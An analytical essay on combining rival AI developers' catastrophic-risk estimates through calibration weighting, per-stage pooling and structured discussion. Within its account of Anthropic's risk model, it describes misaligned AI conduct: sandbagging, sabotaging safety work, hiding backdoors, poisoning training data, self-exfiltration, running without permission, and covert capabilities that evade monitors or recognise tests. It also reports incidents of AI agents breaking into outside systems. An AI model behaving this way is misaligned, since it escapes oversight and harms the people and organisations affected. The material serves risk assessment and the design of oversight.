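Ten seed questions can expose a very overconfident developer but not a mildly overconfident one. Suppose one developer's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, as they should, and another's contain it only 70% of the time. On ten questions, there is a 19% chance that the overconfident developer would miss no more often than the good one. If its ranges contained the truth 80% of the time, the chance would be 38%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the Classical Method, that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

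The size of their errors can also distinguish developers. The table shows roughly how many seed questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, assuming errors are bell-shaped and independent across questions. The first two rows allow for the six possible comparisons between four developers. The last two assume an error correlation of 0.6 between developers.

| What the group wants to detect | Seed questions needed |
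|---|---|
| One developer's typical error is half another's | 25 |
| One developer's typical error is 20% smaller than another's | 240 |
| All four share a bias of one standard deviation | 6 |
| All four share a bias of half a standard deviation | 22 |

The true numbers would be higher because AI questions overlap. A developer that underestimates progress in mathematics will probably underestimate it in programming too, so ten test scores may count as only three or four separate questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to Cooke's score for this overlap.

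Weights based on too few questions are unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it.

The effect of instability on a release decision depends on how correlated the developers' errors are. Assuming no shared bias, the next table shows the chance that the group wrongly goes ahead in Example B, where the right decision is to hold back.

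| | Equal weights | All weight on the best developer | All weight on another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 2.3% | 16% | 16% |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.6 | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| One has half the typical error, independent errors | 1.3% | 2.3% | 16% |
| One has half the typical error, correlation 0.6 | 8.7% | 2.3% | 16% |

If developers' errors are independent, averaging their estimates is better than following one developer, even the most accurate one. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging helps little. Following a developer that is twice as accurate as the others would then cut the error rate by almost three quarters, but following the wrong one would nearly double it. Weighting is therefore most attractive when errors are correlated, as developers' errors probably are, provided that seed questions can identify who is best at estimating catastrophic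 risk.

### Seed questions for AI developers

Cooke and colleagues suggest first imagining an experiment that would answer the real question but that nobody can run. It often resembles smaller experiments that researchers have already carried out but not yet published, and those make good seed questions. For a release, that experiment would be to publish the same model weights in many copies of the world and count the catastrophes. Smaller experiments can measure some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe.

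| Seed question | When the answer arrives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will a model now in training score on a set of tests? | Within months | Tests skill at predicting capability, not harm |
| How many days will outsiders take to remove the safeguards from a newly published model? | Days or weeks | Covers only one early stage of misuse |
| How much more often will novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help? | Months | Each answer requires an expensive trial |
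| How many of the next 100,000 test runs will reach a system outside the test? | Months | Developers do the counting |
| When will an open model match today's best closed model at finding software flaws? | A year or more | May arrive after the decision |

The Irregular incidents would have made a good seed question. In early July 2026, an evaluator could have asked all four developers how many of Anthropic's 141,000 test runs had reached a real organisation's systems. The answer turned out to be three. If a developer had answered "between 0 and 0", both it and the group would have had evidence that it was overconfident in test environments.

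Developers can easily manipulate the outcomes of some of these questions. A developer can tune its model to meet a predicted test score, delay a launch to make a forecast about timing come true, or search less thoroughly for incidents. It also knows more about its own models than its rivals do, so questions about those models would earn it weight for knowledge that doesn't help it judge theirs. The fairest questions concern results that an outside evaluator has but none of the developers has seen. Finding enough of them takes time. In the ice sheet study, the team spent more time agreeing on seed questions than producing them.

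Developers' published risk ratings can't serve as a forecasting record, because nobody can score "very low" against an outcome. The closest thing to a resolved forecast is Anthropic's later decision to raise the rating it had given its models in February 2026, but that concerned the company's own safeguards and gives no comparison with other developers. To build a comparable record, all four developers would have to answer the same questions, with ranges, before the answers were known.

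### From near-term questions to catastrophe

Cooke's evidence comes from seed questions in the experts' own field, which experts answered alongside the questions of real interest. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions of real interest, and the held-out questions in the validation studies were also seed questions. The studies support the idea that someone who forecasts test scores well this year will forecast other test scores well, but they don't show that the skill extends to an unprecedented disaster.

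The best direct evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted near-term events and estimated the long-run risk of disasters such as human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The researchers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

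Accurate forecasters in the tournament held the same spread of views on catastrophic risk as inaccurate ones, so weighting participants by accuracy would have left the pooled risk estimate roughly unchanged. This does not show that accurate forecasters are bad at judging catastrophic risk, because nobody yet knows which long-run estimates were right. The 38 questions may also have been too few to separate participants by accuracy, since the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

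The choice of questions would have mattered more. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts would therefore have received more weight if scored on the AI questions, and superforecasters if scored on the climate questions. Developers will probably have a similar argument over whether to include more questions about capabilities, which will favor a company that expects fast progress, or about real-world harm, which will favor a company that expects little to happen.

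Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters score best on such questions by being the most confident that nothing will go wrong. Scoring developers on harmless releases would have the same effect, and a developer that always said 0% would have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. In Example A, 22 harmless releases would be enough to favour the 0.1% developer over the 10% developer by ten to one, but it would take about 570 to favour the 0.1% developer over a 0.5% developer by as much.

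Seed questions should therefore be mostly about quantities, where a forecast that is too low is penalized as much as one that is too high. The group could also score a simple trend line alongside the developers, and give no extra weight to any developer that fails to beat it.

### What weights can't correct

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If the true risk is 7% and all four developers estimate it at between 0.1% and 1%, no set of weights can bring the pooled estimate above 1%. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so weighting one against the other could have reduced the error but not removed it. Weighting by calibration also doesn't favour developers with independent evidence, since Kallen and Cooke found no significant relation between a panel's calibration and how much its experts' errors depended on one another.

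Seed questions can still reveal a shared bias. Calibration scores are absolute, so if every developer scores close to zero, the group knows they are all wrong and can see in which direction. A large shared bias would become visible after about six independent questions, as the table of question numbers shows, long before the group could rank the developers. The group could then shift its pooled estimate or tighten its stop line. But that is only safe if the developers' estimates of catastrophes have the same bias as their answers to seed questions. The tournament gives some reason to doubt this, because the same people underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

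Weighting also concentrates power. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring set of weights gave all the weight to one expert. Among developers, that would let one company decide on every release, including its own. In Example A, if the most worried developer's weight fell below about 5% and the others shared the rest equally, the average of probabilities would drop below 1% and the release would go ahead.

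Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest on every question. For rival companies, they clearly do not. Cooke's proof covers the seed questions, whose answers eventually become known. A developer could answer those honestly, earn most of the weight, and then report whatever risk suited it for the release, since that estimate would not be scored for years. An evaluator could limit this by capping each developer's weight at, say, 40%, and by giving a developer no weight on its own release.

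## Should developers pool each stage of the risk or only the total?

A developer may judge one part of a risk well and another poorly. One company might know how quickly people strip safeguards from published models, while another knows what a novice can do in a laboratory. An evaluator could use this knowledge by asking each developer for component probabilities, one for each stage in the chain of events leading to catastrophe, and pooling those instead of the totals. The two methods can give very different answers, even when every developer multiplies its own stages correctly.

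### Two developers, two stages

Suppose a release can cause a catastrophe only if the model has a dangerous flaw. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each estimate the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw. Each cell in the first two columns gives these two figures in that order.

| Alder | Birch | Alder's total | Birch's total | Average of the totals | Average each stage, then multiply |
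|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1% | 1%, 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10%, 10% | 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 20%, 2% | 2%, 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 15%, 15% | 1%, 1% | 2.25% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

In the top row, Alder and Birch agree that the total risk is 0.1%, but averaging by stage gives 0.3%. In the second row, averaging by stage also gives 0.3%, which is well below the average of their totals. The choice of method can also change the decision. With a 1% stop line, averaging by stage blocks the release in the third row, which both developers think acceptable, and allows the release in the fourth row, which averaging the totals would block.

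The gap between the two methods is the covariance between the stages:

average of the totals = (average for the flaw) × (average for catastrophe given the flaw) + covariance.

The covariance is found by multiplying each developer's distance from the group's average on one stage by its distance on the other, then averaging the results. In the top row, Alder's estimate is 4.5 percentage points above average for the flaw and 4.5 below for catastrophe, and Birch's estimates are the reverse, so the covariance is −0.2 percentage points. In the second row it is +0.2. Pooling by stage gives a lower figure than pooling the totals if developers who are high on one stage tend to be high on the other, and a higher figure if they tend to be low on the other.

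Whether the higher or lower figure is right depends on how the developers could be wrong. Averaging by stage assumes that either Alder or Birch could be right about the flaw and either could be right about the harm, with all four combinations equally likely. That makes sense if the two stages involve unrelated questions. Averaging the totals assumes that one developer is right about both.

Among rival companies, those with higher estimates for one stage probably have higher estimates for the others. A company under pressure to release will tend to think that its model has few flaws and that those flaws are harmless, and pooling by stage would then understate the risk. The opposite pattern in the top row may arise only because the developers define a flaw differently. If Alder counts minor flaws and Birch counts only serious ones, Alder will report more flaws and less harm from each. Multiplying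 Alder's number of flaws by Birch's harm per flaw then gives a meaningless figure, so the developers need to agree on exact definitions before they compare stages.

### Averaging log odds by stage

Averaging log odds nearly avoids the problem when all the probabilities are small. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and averaging logarithms before or after adding them gives the same result. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so the same is nearly true of log odds. In each of the first two rows, averaging log odds gives 0.105% when developers pool each stage and 0.100% when they pool only the total.

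The method stops working when one stage is likely. Suppose Alder puts the chance of a flaw at 99%, Birch puts it at 10%, and both put the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 1%. Averaging log odds by stage and multiplying the results gives a 0.77% chance of catastrophe, but averaging the log odds of their totals gives 0.32%. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead would give 0.31% either way.

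When a risk is a sum of separate dangers, averaging log odds for each danger can also give a different total from averaging them for the whole, as with the two developers who both put the total at 2.1% but disagreed about which danger was larger. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem for sums but not for products, where averaging log odds roughly works if the probabilities are small. A realistic model of catastrophe contains both sums and products, so neither method is reliable for all of it.

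### Anthropic's factored model

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains such a model. Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards don't prevent. The report covers eight pathways to that harm for Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research (sandbagging) or sabotage particular safety projects. It could hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in governments.

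Anthropic then splits the misalignment that arises by accident in training into three types. Known misalignment is behaviour it already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is

(chance that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent).

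The table shows the words Anthropic uses for each term.

| Type of misalignment | Exists? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, in mild forms | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated separately | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

The total is the sum of the three products, the risk from pathways outside the list, and the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model. The total can't be smaller than its largest part. As thezvi points out, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate misalignment "low", so its overall rating could not have been "very low".

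In February, Anthropic assessed the same eight pathways one at a time, so it used two different breakdowns of one risk within six months. Four companies might well use four different breakdowns. An evaluator could still pool their totals if the companies agreed on the event, but could pool stages only if they also shared a breakdown.

### One claim behind several terms

Several of Anthropic's ratings depend on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade its oversight. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without leaving written traces, disguising their actions and misbehaving only when it was safe to do so. Anthropic can therefore treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that little occurs. If the claim is false, that evidence loses most of its value, and according to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other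 claims would then fail too. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise.

The failure could increase the product a lot because it raises several factors at once. Anthropic gives no numbers, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Each cell is the product of the chance that the misalignment exists, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and the share of cases that safeguards miss.

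| Type of misalignment | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% | 100% × 0.3% × 50% = 0.15% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% × 10% × 40% = 0.04% | 10% × 10% × 80% = 0.8% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% × 2% × 10% = 0.01% | 20% × 5% × 50% = 0.5% |
| Total | 0.06% | 1.45% |

If the claim is false, no single factor rises more than tenfold, but the total rises 24-fold and crosses the 1% stop line. With a 10% chance that the claim is false, the overall risk is 0.2%, and almost three quarters of that comes from the case where it is false. A developer who adjusted each factor separately for the 10% chance and then multiplied them would get only 0.12%, because multiplying the averages leaves out the fact that the factors rise together when the claim fails. This is the same covariance problem, within one developer's estimate.

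It would be better to make the shared claim a stage of its own. Developers could estimate the chance that it is false, then estimate the total risk if it is true and if it is false. If two developers accept every number in the table but put that chance at 2% and 20%, their totals are 0.09% and 0.34%, and they know that they disagree only about whether the claim is likely to be false.

### Which terms could a rival estimate?

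A rival can estimate part of the harm term independently. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test what it can do, and a rival can draw on experience with its own models. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists public evidence separately from what Anthropic shared privately. The public evidence included Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, and METR's own measurement of how long a task the model could complete. Model 2 is harder to assess this way because nobody outside Anthropic can use it without the company's permission.

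Rivals can partly assess the chance that unknown misalignment exists. Anthropic argues that when it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see, and another developer could repeat that experiment on its own models. But Anthropic also argues that its particular training processes are unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment, and a rival would need private access to check that. thezvi singles out these two arguments in this part as especially hard for an outsider to evaluate.

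Estimating the share of harm that safeguards miss requires more private access than estimating the other factors. The share depends on which activities Anthropic monitors, how many alarms its staff follow up and how well it protects the weights. A rival who knew only Anthropic's description of the monitoring would mostly repeat Anthropic's estimate, so pooling the two would add little. An evaluator with staff inside the company could estimate the share instead. METR has already studied capabilities, alignment and monitoring at four developers, and these three subjects roughly match the three factors in the risk estimate.

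Publishing the weights makes the share of harm that safeguards miss much easier to estimate, because it rises to nearly 100% once the developer loses control of the model. With the illustrative numbers, that change raises the total risk from 0.06% to 0.3% if the claim about covert abilities is true. These totals leave out deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk. Rivals could judge the remaining terms if they were allowed to test the model before release.

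### What the stages reveal

Reviewers can accept a total while rejecting part of the argument for it, as METR did with Anthropic's section on automated research. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of Anthropic's team says METR disagreed with some details of the company's 2025 pilot report but agreed with its conclusion. Two parties can also agree on a total for incompatible reasons, as Alder and Birch do in the top row, and their agreement is partly luck if one of them is wrong about a stage.

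Developers who estimate each stage can also see which test would settle a disagreement. Suppose Alder estimates a 10% chance of a flaw and a 1% chance that a flaw would cause harm, for a total of 0.1%. Birch estimates 20% and 50%, for a total of 10%. Their estimates differ by a factor of two for the flaw and fifty for the harm, so more tests for flaws would hardly bring their totals closer.

Evaluators can score the outcomes of some stages, such as detection. After Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, it found a fourth, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed a set of test runs, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious,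 and found no other cases as serious. The first search missed one of the four incidents, but four cases are too few to give a precise miss rate. The wider search is reassuring, but less so if the claim about covert abilities is false, since Claude was one of the reviewers.

An evaluator could run a better test by planting fake misconduct in the records and counting how much of it the monitors catch. Developers could forecast the result, which would give them a track record on one stage of the real risk.

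Pooling by stage helps most when each developer contributes where it knows most. Suppose Alder is typically wrong by a factor of 3 about the flaw and 30 about the harm, while Birch is typically wrong by a factor of 30 about the flaw and 3 about the harm. If their errors are independent and follow bell curves on the log scale, averaging the logarithms of their totals gives a typical error of a factor of 13. Using Alder's estimate for the flaw and Birch's for the harm reduces the typical error to a factor of 5. Averaging the logarithms at each stage with equal weights has no benefit, because it gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the totals.

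### The dispute over long chains

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known estimate of AI risk by stages. He asked how likely six things were by 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

- People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40%).
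- Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways (65%).
- They permanently disempower humanity (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of Carlsmith's six stage estimates is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases at each stage are enough to produce that change. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives 12.7%.

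Critics think splitting a risk into many stages pushes estimates down. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100% and forget that clearing the early hurdles is evidence about the later ones. If Trump's chances had risen from 50% at the first hurdle to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the others, the total would have been about 14%.

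The bias can also go the other way if the chain leads to safety instead of catastrophe. Nate Soares argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that many things have to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. If six things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Anthropic uses chains in both directions. It argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, which makes the risk look small. It also argues that a misbehaving model would probably try repeatedly, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, that Anthropic would detect at least one, and that it would then act in time. If each of those four steps has an 80% chance, the safeguards have only a 41% chance of working. Each step would need a chance of about 95% to raise that to 80%.

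In a long chain of stages, pooling each stage can give a much lower total than pooling only the totals. Suppose two people answer Carlsmith's six questions, and one says 90% to each while the other says 50%. Their totals are 53% and 1.6%, which average to 27%. Averaging their answers at each stage gives 70%, and six stages at 70% multiply to 12%.

The forum post *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) applied a related method to Carlsmith's model. It collected many people's estimates for each step, drew one per step at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to get a range of possible risks. Most of the results were low, and its headline figure was about 1.6%. The method came from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations, which combined uncertain factors in the same way and showed that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us.

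This approach lowers the figure in two ways. Drawing each step separately splits up views that may belong together, which lowers the average in the two-person example from 27% to 12%. Reporting the median instead of the average then lowers the figure to 9%. But a group deciding on an irreversible step needs the average, because a small chance of living in a very dangerous world adds to the risk. The post's argument is more useful as advice about research. If most possible worlds are safe and a few are very dangerous, finding out which kind we are in is very valuable.

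### Missing pathways and misread conditions

A chain covers only the routes to catastrophe that its developer thought of. Anthropic claims that its eight pathways are sufficient, and thezvi disagrees. He points to the events at OpenAI that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, whereas Anthropic's risk model focuses on intentional harm. He also argues that ruling out the eight listed dangers is weak evidence against unlisted ones, because a company prepares for the dangers on its list.

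Developers could add a stage for "anything else" and estimate its risk from how often past incidents followed pathways missing from earlier lists. If half of them did, and the listed pathways carry a risk of 0.06%, a first guess for the total would be 0.12%. Pooling only totals allows for unlisted dangers without an extra stage, although developers may still forget to include them in their estimates.

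People also misjudge how the probability at one stage depends on earlier stages. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped detection, which makes the safeguards less likely to stop it. Suppose monitors catch 90% of misconduct in general but only 30% of misconduct that got past earlier tests. A developer that uses the 90% figure will estimate that 10% escapes instead of 70%, making its total risk estimate seven times too low. If every developer made this mistake, their estimates would all be biased in the same direction.

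### Sharing stages and pooling totals

The safest arrangement seems to be for every developer to estimate the risk at the same stages, calculate its own total, and give the stage estimates and the total to the evaluator, who pools only the totals. Each total then reflects one developer's views across all the stages, and the stage estimates still show where developers disagree. When one developer has much better evidence on a stage, the others can adopt its estimate and recalculate their totals.

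In the top row of the table, Alder and Birch both start with a total risk of 0.1%. Suppose Alder shows Birch the tests that justify its 10% chance of a flaw, and Birch shows Alder the laboratory trials that justify its 10% chance of catastrophe given a flaw. Both then put the total at 1%, which is enough to stop the release.

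## Should developers discuss their estimates before combining them?

After sharing their tests, Alder and Birch agreed on a figure that no average of their original estimates could have produced. Discussion can bring out evidence that the estimates alone don't show, but it can also lead people to copy each other's mistakes, so averaging cancels less of the error.

Exchanging estimates doesn't always reveal the evidence behind them. Suppose Ann and Ben each see one of two tossed coins and must estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing. Once they tell each other what they saw, they know the answer. Two developers are in the same position if one knows its model can design a pathogen and the other knows DNA suppliers would miss the design.

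Developers may still disagree after honestly exchanging estimates. Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people must hold the same estimate if they start from the same probabilities and all know each other's current estimates. Developers don't start from the same probabilities, and Bostrom and colleagues add that whatever makes it hard to share data also makes it hard for everyone to know each other's honest estimates.

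### Three procedures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The facilitator uses a formula, often the median, to summarise each round and combine the final answers. In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100 and their last by a factor of about two. Nobody could check the true number, so we don't know whether the experts got closer to it.

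The IDEA protocol is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and privately give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best guess. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the members discuss why they differ, with no pressure to agree. Everyone then gives a second private estimate. The facilitator combines the estimates only after this second round, usually by taking an equally weighted average.

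The Sheffield method, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also starts with private estimates and a discussion. The group then has to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing everything. Members can keep their own opinions because the question is about the observer. The facilitator uses a formula only to fit a probability curve to the agreed answers. The procedure for earthquake hazard at nuclear sites has a similar aim.

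| | What people exchange | Final judgment | Where a formula combines opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous answers and written reasons | Private | After the last round |
| IDEA | Anonymous answers, then open discussion | Private | After the second estimate |
| Sheffield | Private estimates, then open discussion | Joint | Nowhere |

The Sheffield method suits rival developers least. The company that wants to publish would be in the room while the group decided what the observer believes, and its persistence might sway the group as much as evidence. The group would also produce one number instead of a final estimate from each member, so an evaluator could not apply a floor to a suspiciously low estimate or see that one developer still put the risk at 10%.

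### What happens when groups talk

Sunstein's 2005 law review article *Group Judgments* describes two reasons why people in a discussion keep quiet about what they know. They may take other people's statements as evidence that they are wrong, or they may fear disapproval.

Discussion can produce what psychologists call a hidden profile, in which the group talks about information everyone has and neglects what only one member knows. Four developers would probably spend most of a meeting on the same published papers. Discussion can also cause a cascade, in which the first developer says the risk is low, the second gives this some weight and says the same, and the third withholds a worrying test result because two competent companies seem unconcerned. Groups tend to polarise, ending up further in the direction their members already leaned. If the developers lean towards release, this would have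 the same effect as extremizing their combined risk estimate towards zero.

Sunstein's examples include professionals with a lot at stake. He cites findings that the CIA failed to use information its own staff had about Iraq's weapons, and similar findings about NASA after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. American appeal judges vote more ideologically when they sit with other judges appointed by presidents of the same party. Sunstein also cites research showing that discussion makes people more confident even when it doesn't make them more accurate. That would be a particular problem before an irreversible step, because a group that agrees and feels sure is less likely to ask for another test.

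His suggestions for improving discussion include having members state their beliefs anonymously before they talk, giving them set roles, and asking them to think critically instead of cooperatively. His preferred alternative is an information market, in which people bet on the outcome. This would not work for catastrophes, because a winning bet might be impossible to collect.

### Does discussion beat averaging?

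Sunstein quotes the psychologists Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie, who found that groups tend to do about as well as their average member when nobody can demonstrate the right answer. Averaging the members' estimates usually gives a better result, so ordinary meetings are a worse way to combine estimates than a formula.

Structured exchanges have a better record. In the experiments reviewed in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001), Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. But many of the experiments used simplified versions of Delphi and had students answer general-knowledge questions, so they may not show what specialists could do.

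In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which used IDEA to forecast 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones, and both improved when people discussed their first estimates before making a second. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording. Discussion could help developers in the same way, since their disagreements may partly come from different definitions of a catastrophe or a flaw.

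Showing people each other's numbers without reasons seems to help much less. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students answered each factual question five times. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not improve.

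*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) describes a way to keep the benefits of both discussion and independence. The researchers asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Discussion helped people correct bad guesses, and a mistake in one group did not spread to the rest because the groups did not hear one another.

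Developers could copy this design by holding several small meetings instead of one large one. Each meeting would include one person from each developer and an outsider, and the evaluator would average the results. The groups would be less independent than those in the experiment, because they would all draw on the same companies' evidence and assumptions. People estimating a tower's height can also compare it with familiar objects, which they can't do for catastrophic risk.

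### Agreement without evidence

If people move their estimates closer together only out of politeness, the effect on the decision depends on the pooling rule. Suppose the four developers in Example A see each other's estimates, learn nothing else, and each move halfway towards the group's average on the log odds scale, then do the same again.

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Average of log odds | Average of probabilities |
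|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 10% | 0.86% | 2.9% |
| After one round | 0.29% | 3.0% | 0.86% | 1.2% |
| After two rounds | 0.50% | 1.6% | 0.86% | 0.94% |

The average of log odds doesn't change, because everyone moves towards it. The average of probabilities falls below the 1% stop line after two rounds, even though nobody has new reason to think the release is safe. The rule protects the group only while its members' estimates show their disagreement, so a developer that wants to publish could gain a lot by asking for one more round.

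An evaluator can guard against this by asking developers to explain every change. If the developer at 10% moves to 3%, it should be able to name the test or argument that lowered its estimated odds about fourfold. If it can't, the evaluator could use the developer's earlier estimate.

### The existential-risk tournament

In practice, people who disagree about catastrophic AI risk have shown little sign of changing their estimates too easily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They forecast threats including AI, biology and nuclear weapons, then argued about them in teams. The organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for accurately predicting others' forecasts.

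The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a wider category of catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

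Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing result is unlikely. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Under neutral pivoting, overestimating others' worry in this way would lower the pooled risk estimate.

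The format may have contributed too. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted calls to examine assumptions properly. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Delphi's anonymity protects people from social pressure, but it may also give them little reason to read each other's notes.

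How the organisers asked for probabilities may also affect answers. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. AI specialists are presumably less sensitive to this, but developers should all use the same format and see the same examples before they discuss their estimates, so that they don't debate differences caused by the form.

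### Sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project removed several of these obstacles. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a joint study in which 22 people with opposing views spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. They had video calls as well as online discussion. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

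The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The choice of pooling rule changed the combined estimate far more than the eight weeks of work did. Averaging the log odds of the two groups' medians gives 1.8% before the project and 1.7% after it. Averaging the probabilities gives 12.6% before and 10.1% after.

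The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds the most. A useful crux has to resolve soon and bear on the long-term risk. The institute illustrates the strength of the better cruxes with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about progress on most capabilities and about near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes.

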